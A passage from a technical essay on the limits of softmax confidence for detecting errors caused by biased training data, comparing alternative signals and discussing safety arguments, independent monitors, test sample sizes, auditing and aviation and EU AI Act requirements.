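Even on the network that gained most, about nine tenths of the excess error remained. Gains were larger where softmax confidence ranked predictions less well. On ObjectNet, a photograph collection designed to control for biases such as typical backgrounds, CANARY raised the AUROC by 1.04 points for one version of ViT-B/16 and by almost nothing for another version whose softmax confidence ranked predictions better.

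A cruder distance measure can make error detection worse. In *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), adding the distance to the centre of the predicted class lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.9235 to 0.8814. This distance used all 512 features, including those that softmax confidence already reflects. The experiment tested one network, trained once, and used no shifted data. Shin and Kim also tested two well-known distance scores alone on ViT-B/16, and found that one ranked errors no better than chance (0.49) and the other did worse than chance (0.42).

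Feature distance shares much of the training bias, because the features and the reference images both come from the biased data. If annotators recorded most sick patients in a group as healthy, a new sick patient's image from that group lies close to many training images labeled "healthy". Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect an error if the input is truly typical of the wrong class.

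Distance is less certain to detect errors caused by shortcuts. A patient with a collapsed lung and no chest drain might look unusual among the patients the network calls healthy if the features still describe the lungs. Kina and Petersen's results suggest that they often do. But if the features mainly describe the drain, the patient looks like a healthy patient without one, and the distance is small. The ImageNet shifts don't show which happens.

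### Small changes to the input

Another approach is to change the input slightly and check whether the prediction stays the same. A prediction that never changes seems more reliable than one that changes when the image is rotated by two degrees. Kalita and Singh tested this with six mild changes: rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and compression. Their consistency score averages the share of changes that keep the predicted label and a measure of how little the confidence moves.

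On undamaged images, the score was worse than softmax confidence for every family of networks tested. For the pretrained convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence, and it required seven runs of the network instead of one. The AUROC for the share of unchanged labels alone was 0.700.

A simple inequality explains why. Let the margin $\gamma$ be the gap between the two highest logits, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in all the logits when the image changes. The predicted label can change only if

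$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\, \lVert \Delta \rVert.$$

For the nurse's record from the injury survey, the logits for strain, bruise and fracture were 4, 2 and 1, so the margin is 2. The smallest change that makes the strain and bruise logits equal lowers strain by 1 and raises bruise by 1. This change has norm $\lVert \Delta \rVert = \sqrt{2}$, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

Whether a label changes depends on the margin, which the original output already contains, and on how far the logits move. Stability can therefore add information only if the logits move differently for right and wrong predictions with the same margin. Kalita and Singh compared predictions with similar margins and found almost no such difference. The size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515.

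Stability measures helped detect errors when something in the input had inflated the confidence. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A score based on blurring alone had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. But the benefit largely depended on having labelled examples of the same problem. When Kalita and Singh combined the stability measures with softmax confidence, the AUROC rose by 0.13 if they fitted the combination on the same kind of noise, but by only 0.002 if they fitted it on other kinds of damage.

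They also tested training bias directly. In one experiment, they removed most of the training images of two CIFAR-10 classes and tested the network on equal numbers of all ten classes:

| Training images kept for the two classes | Images of these classes classified correctly | Changes that left the predicted label the same |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 87% |
| 10% | 48% | 81% |
| 2% | 9% | 82% |

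In the last row, the network was wrong about 91% of the images, yet its predictions stayed the same under 82% of the changes. A wrong class frequency has this effect because it adds the same constant to the logits for every version of the image. If a class has one fiftieth as many training images as each other class, its starting odds relative to each of them are 1 to 50. If the evidence in an image favours the rare class by 10 to 1, the odds are still 5 to 1 for the common class. A slightly brighter copy changes the prediction only if its evidence favours the rare class by more than 50 to 1.

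Retinal scans gave a similar result without any planted bias. In the OCTMNIST dataset, drusen (small deposits under the retina) make up 8% of the training images and 25% of the test images. A pretrained network recognised only 12% of the drusen images, and its wrong predictions for them were as stable as its other predictions, so stability did not reveal the errors. Correcting the logits using the test set's known class frequencies raised the share of drusen images recognised from 14% to 53%, averaged over all the models tested.

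The same reasoning applies to a shortcut that the changes leave intact. For example, brightening an X-ray, blurring it or rotating it by two degrees leaves a chest drain visible. Matton and colleagues got better results by changing the shortcut itself, but they had to know what the shortcut was.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several trained networks by averaging their outputs or treating disagreement between them as a warning. This helps when errors come from chance differences in training, such as random starting weights, but it can't be expected to help when every network learns the same wrong association.

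Suppose member $m$ gives a case the log-odds

$$t + b + e_m,$$

where $t$ is the correct value, $b$ is an error caused by biased data and $e_m$ is a random error that differs between members. Averaging $M$ independent members divides the variance of the random error by $M$. It leaves $b$ unchanged, and the disagreement between members depends only on the $e_m$.

The earlier patient's lungs favour disease by 3 to 1, but the network classifies the patient as healthy with 97% confidence because there is no drain. In a clinic where half of the patients without a drain are sick, $t$ is $\ln 3 = 1.1$ and $b$ is $\ln(1/99) = -4.6$. If the ensemble members' random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, about two thirds of the members give a confidence between 95% and 98% that the patient is healthy. The members agree closely even though the true probability of disease is 75%.

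This calculation assumes that all ensemble members rely on the drain equally. If some relied on it less, their disagreement with the others could reveal the problem. But ordinary training rewards every member for using the drain, since all are trained on the same data with the same loss.

Ensembles and similar methods have had varied results in detecting errors. Kalita and Singh trained five final layers on top of one pretrained network and averaged them, which raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.851 to 0.854. This is a weak test because the five members shared all their features, so their predictions could not differ much. In Jaeger and colleagues' comparison, Monte Carlo dropout improved the results of convolutional networks on most ordinary test sets. But for a vision transformer on tissue from a new hospital, the average error rate among accepted predictions was 30.4% with dropout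 and 6.3% without it.

Disagreement between dropout runs also did not specifically indicate missing knowledge. Jaeger and colleagues found that it had no advantage over other dropout scores for new classes, where it should in theory be most useful because the training data provide no evidence about them.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Some detectors check only whether an input resembles the training data, not whether the prediction is right. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the wrong target, because a network can classify an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one wrongly. In one example, doubling the brightness of CIFAR-10 images lowered accuracy from 94% to 80%. A detector that rejected all the brighter images would discard four correct predictions for every wrong one.

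To find how well such a detector could perform at best, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect one, which rejected every unfamiliar input and accepted every familiar one. They tested it in 54 settings, 18 of which used images of new classes. In most of those 18, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were damaged or altered to mislead the network.

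The share it misses depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of 10,000 familiar images and on every image of a new class:

| Images of new classes | Errors on familiar images | Errors on new classes | Share of errors a perfect detector finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 600 | 10,000 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 100 | 600 | 100 | 14% |

A detector can look much more useful on a test set with as many unfamiliar images as familiar ones than it would be in a clinic where new conditions are rare.

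In practice, a detector can also catch more errors of one kind while missing more of another. Jaeger and colleagues tested a score based on distance from the training features of a vision transformer. In one test, with images of new classes added to CIFAR-100, the average error rate among accepted predictions was 21.9% with this score and 23.8% with softmax confidence. With unfamiliar members of known classes, the rate was 15.8% with this score and 7.0% with softmax confidence.

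Only one of the four forms of training bias, missing kinds of input, makes individual inputs unfamiliar. When a disease becomes rarer, each X-ray still looks like those in the training data. When annotators have mislabelled a group of patients, the training data still contain plenty of patients like them. An X-ray of a sick patient without a drain shows an unusual combination of features, but the diseased lungs and the absence of a drain are each familiar. Even missing classes are hard to detect when their features overlap with those of known classes, as with the network that represented dogs almost exactly as it represented cats.

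### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single predicted label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. In a common version, the developer records the probability that the network gave to the correct label in each labelled calibration case. If 95% of these probabilities are at least 0.10, the set for a new case contains every label with a probability of at least 0.10. For the nurse's record, the probabilities are 0.844 for strain, 0.114 for bruise and 0.042 for fracture, so the set contains strain and bruise.

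Conformal prediction sets with a 95% target contain the right label at least 95% of the time, apart from a small correction for the number of calibration cases. This holds for any network, however poorly calibrated. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Using the network at a new hospital with different patients breaks this condition.

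With two classes, a system can accept a prediction when the set contains exactly one label. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, point out that the error rate of these accepted predictions differs from the chosen level, and that earlier work often got it wrong. A set with both labels is never an error, and an empty set always is. If $\varepsilon$ is the overall error rate, the rate among accepted predictions is therefore

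$$\Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{one label}) = \frac{\varepsilon - \Pr(\text{empty set})}{\Pr(\text{one label})}.$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.05$, no prediction sets are empty and 40% of them contain exactly one label, then 12.5% of the accepted predictions are wrong. Someone who thought "95% guaranteed" applied to the accepted predictions would expect at most 5% to be wrong. When the calibration set is fixed in advance, as it usually is in practice, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues add a further allowance for its limited size.

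The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, measured coverage by group, using answers from 4,591 US adults about the effect they expected AI to have. Models predicted each answer on a five-point scale. The prediction sets were meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time, and overall they did so in 90% to 91% of cases. But in a typical random split of the data, coverage differed between the best- and worst-covered of 12 groups defined by race and education by 13.5 percentage points for boosted decision trees and 13.0 for a small neural network.

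Part of that gap is due to chance. The smallest group had only about 30 people in each test set, so its measured coverage would vary by about 5 points even if its true coverage were exactly 90%. Averaged over 100 splits, coverage with the boosted trees ranged from 86.7% for Black respondents with a college degree to 92.3% for respondents in the "Asian/Other" category with some college education. This 5.6-point difference is a better estimate of the inequality that isn't due to chance.

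One fix is to choose a separate threshold for each group, which in theory guarantees 90% coverage within every group. In this survey, it raised coverage for Black respondents with a college degree to 92.5%, but the typical gap between the best and worst groups grew from 13.5 to 14.7 points. Some groups had as few as 32 calibration cases, so their thresholds were unstable. Rafe and Das got a slightly smaller gap (13.3 points) by moving each group's threshold towards the common one. In every version, the prediction sets were not very informative, containing more than three of the five possible answers on average.

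It is also possible to certify the error rate of accepted predictions directly. Gogulapati did this by computing an upper limit on the error rate for each of 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration set size, strict enough to hold for all of them at once with 95% confidence. If a threshold accepts $m$ calibration images without a single error, the limit is

$$1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{315}\right)^{1/m}.$$

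To certify an error rate of at most 5%, a threshold must accept at least 171 images if none are misclassified, and more if any are. With 250 calibration images, no threshold on the scores that included feature distance could meet this requirement. With 1,000, a threshold on the entropy of the softmax output could accept 85% of the test images, and 2% of those were misclassified.

Both kinds of guarantee apply to the recorded labels in the calibration population. If annotators missed most of the sick patients in a group, a prediction set can contain the recorded label but omit the true one. Conformal prediction corrects for errors in the network's probabilities, but not for errors in the calibration data.

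### Two deployments with the same inputs

Better engineering can't make the alternatives to softmax confidence give the right accuracy in every possible deployment. Two deployments can receive exactly the same inputs but have different true labels. Any signal computed from the inputs, the network and the training data has the same values in both, so it can't give the right accuracy for both if the network's predictions are more accurate in one than in the other.

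Two deployments can match in this way without anything exotic. Suppose a network was trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. In these data, 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy had a suspicious X-ray. The network predicts disease for a suspicious image, with 89% confidence, and health for a clear one, with 82% confidence. In use, only 170 of every 1,000 images are suspicious. There are at least two possible explanations:

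| Per 1,000 patients | Deployment A: the disease is rarer | Deployment B: suspicious images are rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious images | 170 | 170 |
| Sick patients among them | 80 | 151 |
| Clear images | 830 | 830 |
| Sick patients among them | 20 | 151 |
| Accuracy of "disease" predictions | 47% | 89% |
| Accuracy of all predictions | 89% | 83% |

In deployment A, 10% of patients are sick, and the disease looks the same as it did in training. In deployment B, each kind of image has the same probability of disease as in training, but fewer patients have the suspicious kind. A threshold of 0.85 accepts the 170 "disease" predictions in each deployment. More than half of them are wrong in A, compared with about one in nine in B.

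Nobody could distinguish A from B using unlabelled data alone, however much they had. Feature distances, stability under small changes and ensemble disagreement would be the same in both, image by image. EM, the method for estimating prevalence from unlabelled cases, would give 10% in both deployments because it assumes that the disease looks the same as in training. That estimate would be correct in A but too low in B, where 30% of patients are sick.

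*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about when a classifier's accuracy in use can be determined. Suppose someone knows the training distribution perfectly, including labels, and knows exactly which inputs occur in use. Without restrictions on the classifier, this person can determine its accuracy in use if and only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about how the data changed, fixes the true probability of each label for each input.

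Once the label probabilities are fixed, we can calculate the accuracy of any classifier. But if two sets of label probabilities both remain possible, they must disagree about some inputs, and a classifier that predicts the disputed label on those inputs has a different accuracy under each set. Estimating accuracy without labels is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new population, so no single method works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the same pair of explanations as in the table, using two overlapping normal distributions instead of two kinds of image.

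Label-free signals can still be useful despite this result, because real shifts are often milder than the worst case. Garg and colleagues also propose a method that works well in practice. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation cases below it equals the validation error rate. If 10% of validation predictions are wrong, 10% fall below the threshold. If 25% of new, unlabelled cases fall below it, the method estimates 75% accuracy.

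Across many kinds of shifted data, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Kalita and Singh found an average error of about 5 percentage points on damaged CIFAR-10 images. The method assumes that errors after deployment will have low confidence about as often as they did before. When a shortcut stops working, the classifier makes errors with high confidence, which breaks this assumption. The method would give the same estimate for deployments A and B.

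The argument applies only to signals that add no new information about the true labels. The corrections that worked against training bias all used such information: a new clinic's prevalence, the drain status together with a judgement that its link to the disease was accidental, or a few labelled cases from the place of use. In the example, checking 20 of the patients with suspicious images would usually be enough to distinguish A from B, since about 9 would be sick in A and about 18 in B.

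### Output entropy during training

One recent result seems to contradict this limit. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Trust Experience* that the entropy of a network's softmax output can reveal biased training phases. They trained a small ten-class network for 20,000 steps. For the first 6,000 steps, they labeled every "3" as "8" and every "5" as "6", and all later labels were correct. Entropy distinguished biased from clean training steps with an AUROC of 0.81.

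This figure concerns training steps, so it doesn't show that entropy can identify a wrong prediction. It may not show that entropy detects bias either, because the biased phase always came first and entropy normally falls as a network learns. With ten classes, entropy starts near $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ and approaches zero as the network becomes confident. Early steps would therefore tend to have higher entropy than later ones even if every label had been correct. The experiment as described had no comparison run with correct labels throughout.

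Zhang and colleagues also note that entropy stayed low after the correct labels returned, although accuracy recovered to about 98%. They interpret this as lasting damage from the early bias. But low entropy is also expected of any network that classifies 98% of cases correctly.

The argument about two deployments also applies to training. A second world could have the same images and the same sequence of labels, but with the labels correct for the first 6,000 steps and wrong afterwards. With the same starting weights, the network would go through identical states in both worlds, with the same entropy at every step. A sudden change in the labels might be detectable in the training record, but the record could not show which phase had the wrong labels.

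## What softmax confidence can support in a safety argument

A safety argument, or safety case, gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It usually starts from a claim about the whole system, such as "this car does not expose people to unreasonable risk", and breaks it down until every part rests on a test result, an analysis or a stated assumption. A confidence threshold is used near the bottom of this breakdown, as a reason to believe that few of a classifier's errors will reach the rest of the system. A confident error violates a requirement that Willers and colleagues suggest for a car's object detector: the detector must detect every object relevant to safety, or else give a low confidence so that the car can rely on other information.

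### Unrepresentative data and unreliable confidence

Willers and colleagues list nine safety concerns about neural networks in driving, with unrepresentative data first and unreliable confidence fifth. A concern can leave a weakness in the network, and the network produces a wrong output when some condition triggers that weakness. In the collapsed-lung example, the concern is unrepresentative training data, the weakness is reliance on chest drains, and the trigger is a sick patient without a drain.

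They also match each concern with possible remedies, which shows how closely the concerns about data and confidence are connected. Reliable confidence is one of their remedies for unrepresentative data, as well as for changes over time, rare situations and sensitivity to small changes in the input. But they warn that confidence can be arbitrarily high for inputs far from the training data, so this remedy is least dependable where unrepresentative data make it most necessary. If a developer answers the concern about data by pointing to the confidence threshold, and the concern about confidence by pointing to good calibration on held-out data from the same source, each answer depends on the other and neither concern is resolved.

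Willers and colleagues recommend only labelling guidelines for dealing with poor labels. They do not recommend using confidence, which fits the earlier finding that a network can reproduce a systematic labelling mistake with high confidence.

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) expanded the list to fourteen concerns in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. They split unrepresentative data into four: the difficulty of specifying the conditions of use, incomplete coverage of those conditions, biases in the data, and mismatches such as a different camera. They listed unreliable confidence as "uncertainty quantification challenges" and connected it directly to the data concerns, stating that a network's estimate of its own uncertainty is subject to the same generalisation errors as its other predictions.

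Abrecht and colleagues also argue that softmax values can't be read as probabilities of being correct, because softmax assumes a fixed set of classes and a car can encounter things outside them. That claim is too strong for familiar inputs, because a network can be well calibrated on those, but the softmax value alone isn't enough to tell whether an input is familiar.

### The premises behind accepting an output

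The case for relying on a confident output has three premises:

1. The output's confidence passed the threshold.
2. In tests, outputs that passed the threshold were right at rate $r$.
3. The tests represent use, including each group that matters.

The conclusion is that we can rely on this output. The argument uses the measured rate $r$, not the confidence value, so the confidence values don't need to be calibrated. If outputs with 99.9% confidence were right 97% of the time, and 97% is good enough for the task, the argument can still succeed.

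The premise that the output passed the threshold is easy to defend, since the system computes the confidence and can record it. However, developers often convert or compress a trained network to run on a vehicle's hardware, which could move outputs across the threshold. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to verify that such changes have not harmed the model's properties. But confident errors also pass the threshold, so this premise can't support the conclusion by itself.

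The test result also has a good defence, because a large enough held-out set measures $r$ precisely, regardless of what the network has learned or how well anyone understands it. The measurement can still be wrong if nearly identical video frames appear in both the training and test sets, or if developers keep adjusting the network until it does well on the test. EASA warns in its guidance that returning to development after a test may invalidate the test set and require a new one.

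Biased labels are a more serious threat to the test result, because a prediction counts as right when it agrees with the test label, and test labels may contain the same mistakes as the training labels. Fixing this requires labels from another source, such as CT scans for collapsed lungs.

Wrong class frequencies, shortcuts and missing kinds of input break the premise that the tests represent use when they affect the test data. A network trained on badly biased data can still support a sound argument if the test cases come from the place where it will be used, since the test would then reveal its confident errors. But developers commonly split one collection into training and test data, so both parts have the same bias.

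Suppose 1% of the accepted outputs in a test are for misaligned cases, where a shortcut points to the wrong label. The classifier labels 20% of these and 99.8% of the rest correctly, so $r$ is 99.0%. If misaligned cases make up 10% of accepted outputs in use, the first two premises still hold, but only 91.8% of accepted outputs are correct, and errors rise from about 100 to 818 per 10,000.

Engineers can best defend the claim that their tests represent real use by restricting that use. They specify an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. A car that drives only on motorways in daylight needs test data only for those conditions. Willers and colleagues recommend specifying the relevant variations, checking how often they occur in the collected data, and then analysing the raw data for gaps that the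 specification missed.

This works for variations that someone has thought of. Abrecht and colleagues point out that no one can fully specify the domain, because the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. A specification for an X-ray system might list scanners, patient ages and diseases but omit chest drains. Their partial solution is to collect data under varied real conditions, so that unspecified details also vary. Unlabelled data can't settle the question in general, since two deployments can have the same inputs but different true labels.

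Even if all three premises hold, $r$ is the accuracy across all accepted outputs. It is a reasonable guide to a single case when we know nothing more about that case, and doctors and insurers often reason from such rates. But if a doctor knows that a patient has no drain, the accuracy for patients without drains is more relevant.

Whether $r$ is high enough also depends on how much harm the errors would do. Abrecht and colleagues note that mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck, but ordinary cross-entropy does not account for this difference. Willers and colleagues note that a car travelling at 30 km/h will probably do no harm if it fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. A safety argument should therefore include the rate of dangerous errors as well as the overall error rate.

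### When one fault disables both the classifier and its check

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault disables two parts of a system that were supposed to protect against each other's failures. A classifier and its softmax confidence are especially vulnerable to such failures because they share weights and training data.

A confidence threshold can catch a smaller share of errors in use than it did in testing. Suppose a classifier is wrong in 1% of cases, and 90% of its errors in testing had confidence below the threshold. At that rate, confident errors would occur in 0.1% of cases. But if half of the errors in use come from a shortcut, and only 10% of those have low confidence, the shortcut causes confident errors in 0.45% of cases. Other faults, 90% of which still have low confidence, cause them in another 0.05%. The total is 0.5%, five times the estimate from testing, although the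 classifier's overall error rate hasn't changed.

A safety check that doesn't learn from the classifier's training data can avoid the bias in that data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes a factory robot that must not collide with people. A laser measures the distance to any obstacle, and a rule compares that distance with the robot's braking distance. At 2 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1 metre to stop, so it should brake before an obstacle comes that close. The rule has no training data that could be biased, and it works whether or not a classifier recognises the obstacle as a person.

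Such rules are harder to write when the right action depends on what the object is. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a car that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for another vehicle. A simple laser can't tell the two apart, and stopping for everything would make the car much less useful. Similarly, no simple rule about pixel values can identify a collapsed lung in an X-ray.

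A separate monitor also isn't necessarily independent of the classifier. Ferreira and colleagues classify methods that threshold softmax confidence as "external" monitors because developers can add them without retraining the network. An external monitor in this sense can still fail for the same reasons as the classifier. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its inputs, can flag images that it reproduces badly. But if it was trained on the same X-rays as the classifier, which include many healthy patients without drains, it may reproduce an X-ray of a sick patient without a drain well and not flag it.

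Independence from the classifier also does not guarantee good error detection. Ferreira and colleagues call it a double-edged sword for monitors that see only the input, because these monitors have no information about where the particular classifier is weak. They consider such monitors effective when the operational design domain is clearly defined and the classifier is reliably free of errors within it. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can make errors within that domain.

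Even two sensors with no shared data or software can fail together. Let $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ be the probabilities that the first and second fail under conditions $x$, and suppose that their failures are independent once the conditions are fixed. Averaged over all conditions, the probability that both fail is

$$\mathbb{E}[a(x)\,b(x)] = \mathbb{E}[a(x)]\;\mathbb{E}[b(x)] + \operatorname{Cov}\bigl(a(x), b(x)\bigr).$$

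The covariance is positive if the same conditions are difficult for both. For example, suppose a camera and a laser each miss 0.1% of obstacles in clear air and 10% in fog, and that 10% of driving is in fog. Each then misses 1.09% of obstacles overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 0.012% as the share of obstacles that both miss. If their misses are independent within each weather condition, the true share is 0.100%, more than eight times as high.

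A developer who claims independence therefore needs to show it by measuring how many of the classifier's confident errors the second check catches, separately for each group and condition that matters. The second check's overall success rate isn't enough, because it includes many cases where the classifier was right.

### Stopping at low confidence and proceeding at high confidence

A confidence threshold can be used to stop a system or to let it proceed, and these uses need different amounts of evidence. Willers and colleagues suggest that when confidence is low, a car could give more weight to other sensors, start an emergency manoeuvre or hand control to the driver. If the classifier was right, the result is a delay or an unnecessary intervention. A safety argument for this use needs evidence that the fallback is safe and doesn't occur too often, but it doesn't need evidence of how accurate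 the confident outputs are.

The fallback can still cause harm. Braking suddenly on a motorway is dangerous, a driver may not be ready to take over, and a human reviewer can make mistakes. A system can also stop for reasons other than low confidence. Varshney advises having a person examine cases with rare combinations of features, so the system would stop on those cases even when the classifier's confidence is high.

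A confidence threshold stops some outputs and lets others through, and the evidence it needs depends on how much the safety argument relies on it. Suppose a car is already safe enough because a laser and a braking rule prevent collisions, whatever its classifier predicts. A low-confidence warning is then extra protection, and the argument holds even if the warning misses every error. But if the car is safe enough only because the threshold is supposed to remove 90% of the classifier's errors, the argument relies on the remaining outputs being right. That claim needs evidence from deployment, or from test cases shown to represent deployment.

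In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes a similar distinction for AI-based tools that approved organisations use. Under the proposal, a tool may not need formal qualification if people or other systems fully and independently verify its outputs. If safety depends on outputs that are not verified this way, the organisation should have the tool qualified, to a standard that rises with the risk. Accepting a classification because of its softmax confidence falls into the second category, since the confidence comes from the same classifier as the output.

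### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a developer checks $n$ independent accepted cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The largest error rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. Finding no errors in 300 cases therefore supports a claim of at most 1 error in 100, with 95% confidence in the statistical sense. A claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 cases. Any errors in the sample raise the number:

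| Errors found | Cases needed for 1 in 100 | For 1 in 1,000 | For 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

The developer must fix the sample size in advance. A developer who found an error after 2,900 cases and kept testing until the numbers looked good enough would have less than 95% confidence in the result.

The claim needs 3,000 accepted cases with true labels from each group. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, the minority made up 10% of cases, and a threshold of 1 accepted 38% of minority cases. The developer would therefore need about 7,900 minority cases to get 3,000 accepted ones, or 79,000 cases from the whole population if they couldn't select by group. With ten groups, the developer needs about 5,300 accepted cases from each for all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence.

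The cases must also be independent. If 3,000 video frames come from 30 short clips and the frames in each clip are nearly identical, they provide little more evidence than 30 cases, and 30 cases support a claim of only about 1 error in 10. Retraining the network or lowering the threshold changes which outputs the system accepts, so earlier results no longer establish the error rate directly.

Refuting a false claim takes far fewer cases. In the same example, 82% of accepted predictions for the minority were wrong, so three randomly chosen ones would include at least one error more than 99% of the time. A small labelled sample from each group is therefore worth having even when the developer can't label 3,000 cases.

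Adding a second check, so that the classifier doesn't have to meet the strict target of 1 in 1,000 alone, saves little testing overall. Together they meet the target if the classifier makes at most 1 confident error in 100 accepted cases and the second check misses at most 1 in 10 of those errors. But to show that the second check misses at most 1 in 10, it must be tested on about 30 confident errors and catch them all. At a rate of 1 in 100, finding those errors takes about 3,000 accepted cases.

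The saving is larger if testers can find errors deliberately, for example by looking for patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain. To do this, they must know about the shortcut, and the errors they find must resemble those that occur in use. Simulation can also supply rare cases cheaply, but Willers and colleagues warn that synthetic data can look realistic to people while differing from real data in ways that affect a network. Training methods such as group DRO may lower the worst group's error rate, but the developer still needs labelled cases to show that they have.

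### Auditing accepted outputs

A system in use can supply these cases if an auditor regularly checks a random sample of its accepted outputs. Reviewing only low-confidence outputs doesn't help, because accuracy below the threshold may be a poor guide to accuracy above it. The auditor needs reference labels that don't share the errors in the training labels, and should judge each case before seeing the classifier's prediction.

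Suppose a system accepts 10,000 outputs a day and an auditor checks 100 of them at random. After 30 days, the auditor has 3,000 cases, enough to support a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000 for the whole system. The audit would include only about one case a day from a group that makes up 1% of accepted outputs, so collecting 3,000 from that group would take more than eight years. If the system can identify the group, the auditor can instead check all 100 of its accepted cases each day and finish in 30 days. The auditor must give these cases less weight when estimating the overall error rate, because they are over-represented in the sample.

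Unlike checks of known groups, random sampling can also reveal groups that nobody has noticed. Suppose such a group makes up 1% of accepted outputs and 80% of its predictions are wrong. A random audit of 100 cases a day would find between five and six of these errors a week on average, and the auditor could then look for what they have in common. Searching among confident predictions for likely mistakes, as Lakkaraju and colleagues propose, can find such a group sooner, but the error rate among the cases it selects doesn't estimate the error rate among all accepted outputs.

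Audits find errors only after the system has acted on them. If a single error could kill someone, the evidence has to come before the system acts. One source is a trial in which the classifier runs at the intended site but people make all the decisions. This supplies cases from the deployment distribution without exposing anyone to the classifier's errors. Once the system is in use, audits can show whether conditions have changed.

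### What standards and law require

Engineers wrote most older safety standards for conventional software, whose behaviour people specify in detail. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022) cite a review of automotive safety that found that about 40% of software safety methods don't apply to machine learning. They also note that standards recommend monitoring a system while it runs, but that a deep network's prediction probability can't guarantee that a monitor will predict failures.

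The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since published a specification for AI in road vehicles, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It contains guidance on analysing and validating datasets, designing thresholds, collecting data from vehicles in use and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument. ISO explains in the introduction that it could not set detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk, because AI applications are too varied and the technology changes too fast. The document instead sets out principles for building a safety argument specific to each project. A developer who follows it still has to show why a particular threshold is adequate. ISO has marked the specification for revision.

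European aviation guidance is more specific about data. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, applicants should confirm that the operational design domain and the training, validation and test data are appropriate. They should also feed the test results back into the safety assessment, and test how the model behaves on inputs outside the training distribution and in adverse conditions such as snow or fog. EASA ran a two-year research project to help with this, and its *MLEAP Final Report* includes a guide to choosing methods for checking whether a dataset is complete and representative.

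The 2024 document is non-binding guidance. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that adds further AI techniques and more automated systems, and it took comments until August 12. EASA is also preparing formal rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference still describes the November 2025 specifications as a proposal.

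The Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Articles 10 and 15 set requirements for high-risk AI systems. Under the text adopted in 2024, these were to apply from August 2026 for many uses and from August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. The European Commission (2025) proposed amendments to the Act, including later dates for these requirements, as part of a programme to lighten regulatory burdens.

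Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. Developers must consider the particular setting in which people will use the system, which is directly relevant to whether the tests represent that use. They must also examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety, especially "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations" (as quoted in an EASA presentation), which happens when a classifier retrains on its own accepted predictions.

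Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The article doesn't mention confidence in individual outputs or set an acceptable rate of confident errors. A developer could truthfully report high average accuracy even if most of the accepted outputs for a small group were wrong. Whether the test data were "sufficiently representative", as the Act requires, would then depend on how many cases from that group the developer had tested.
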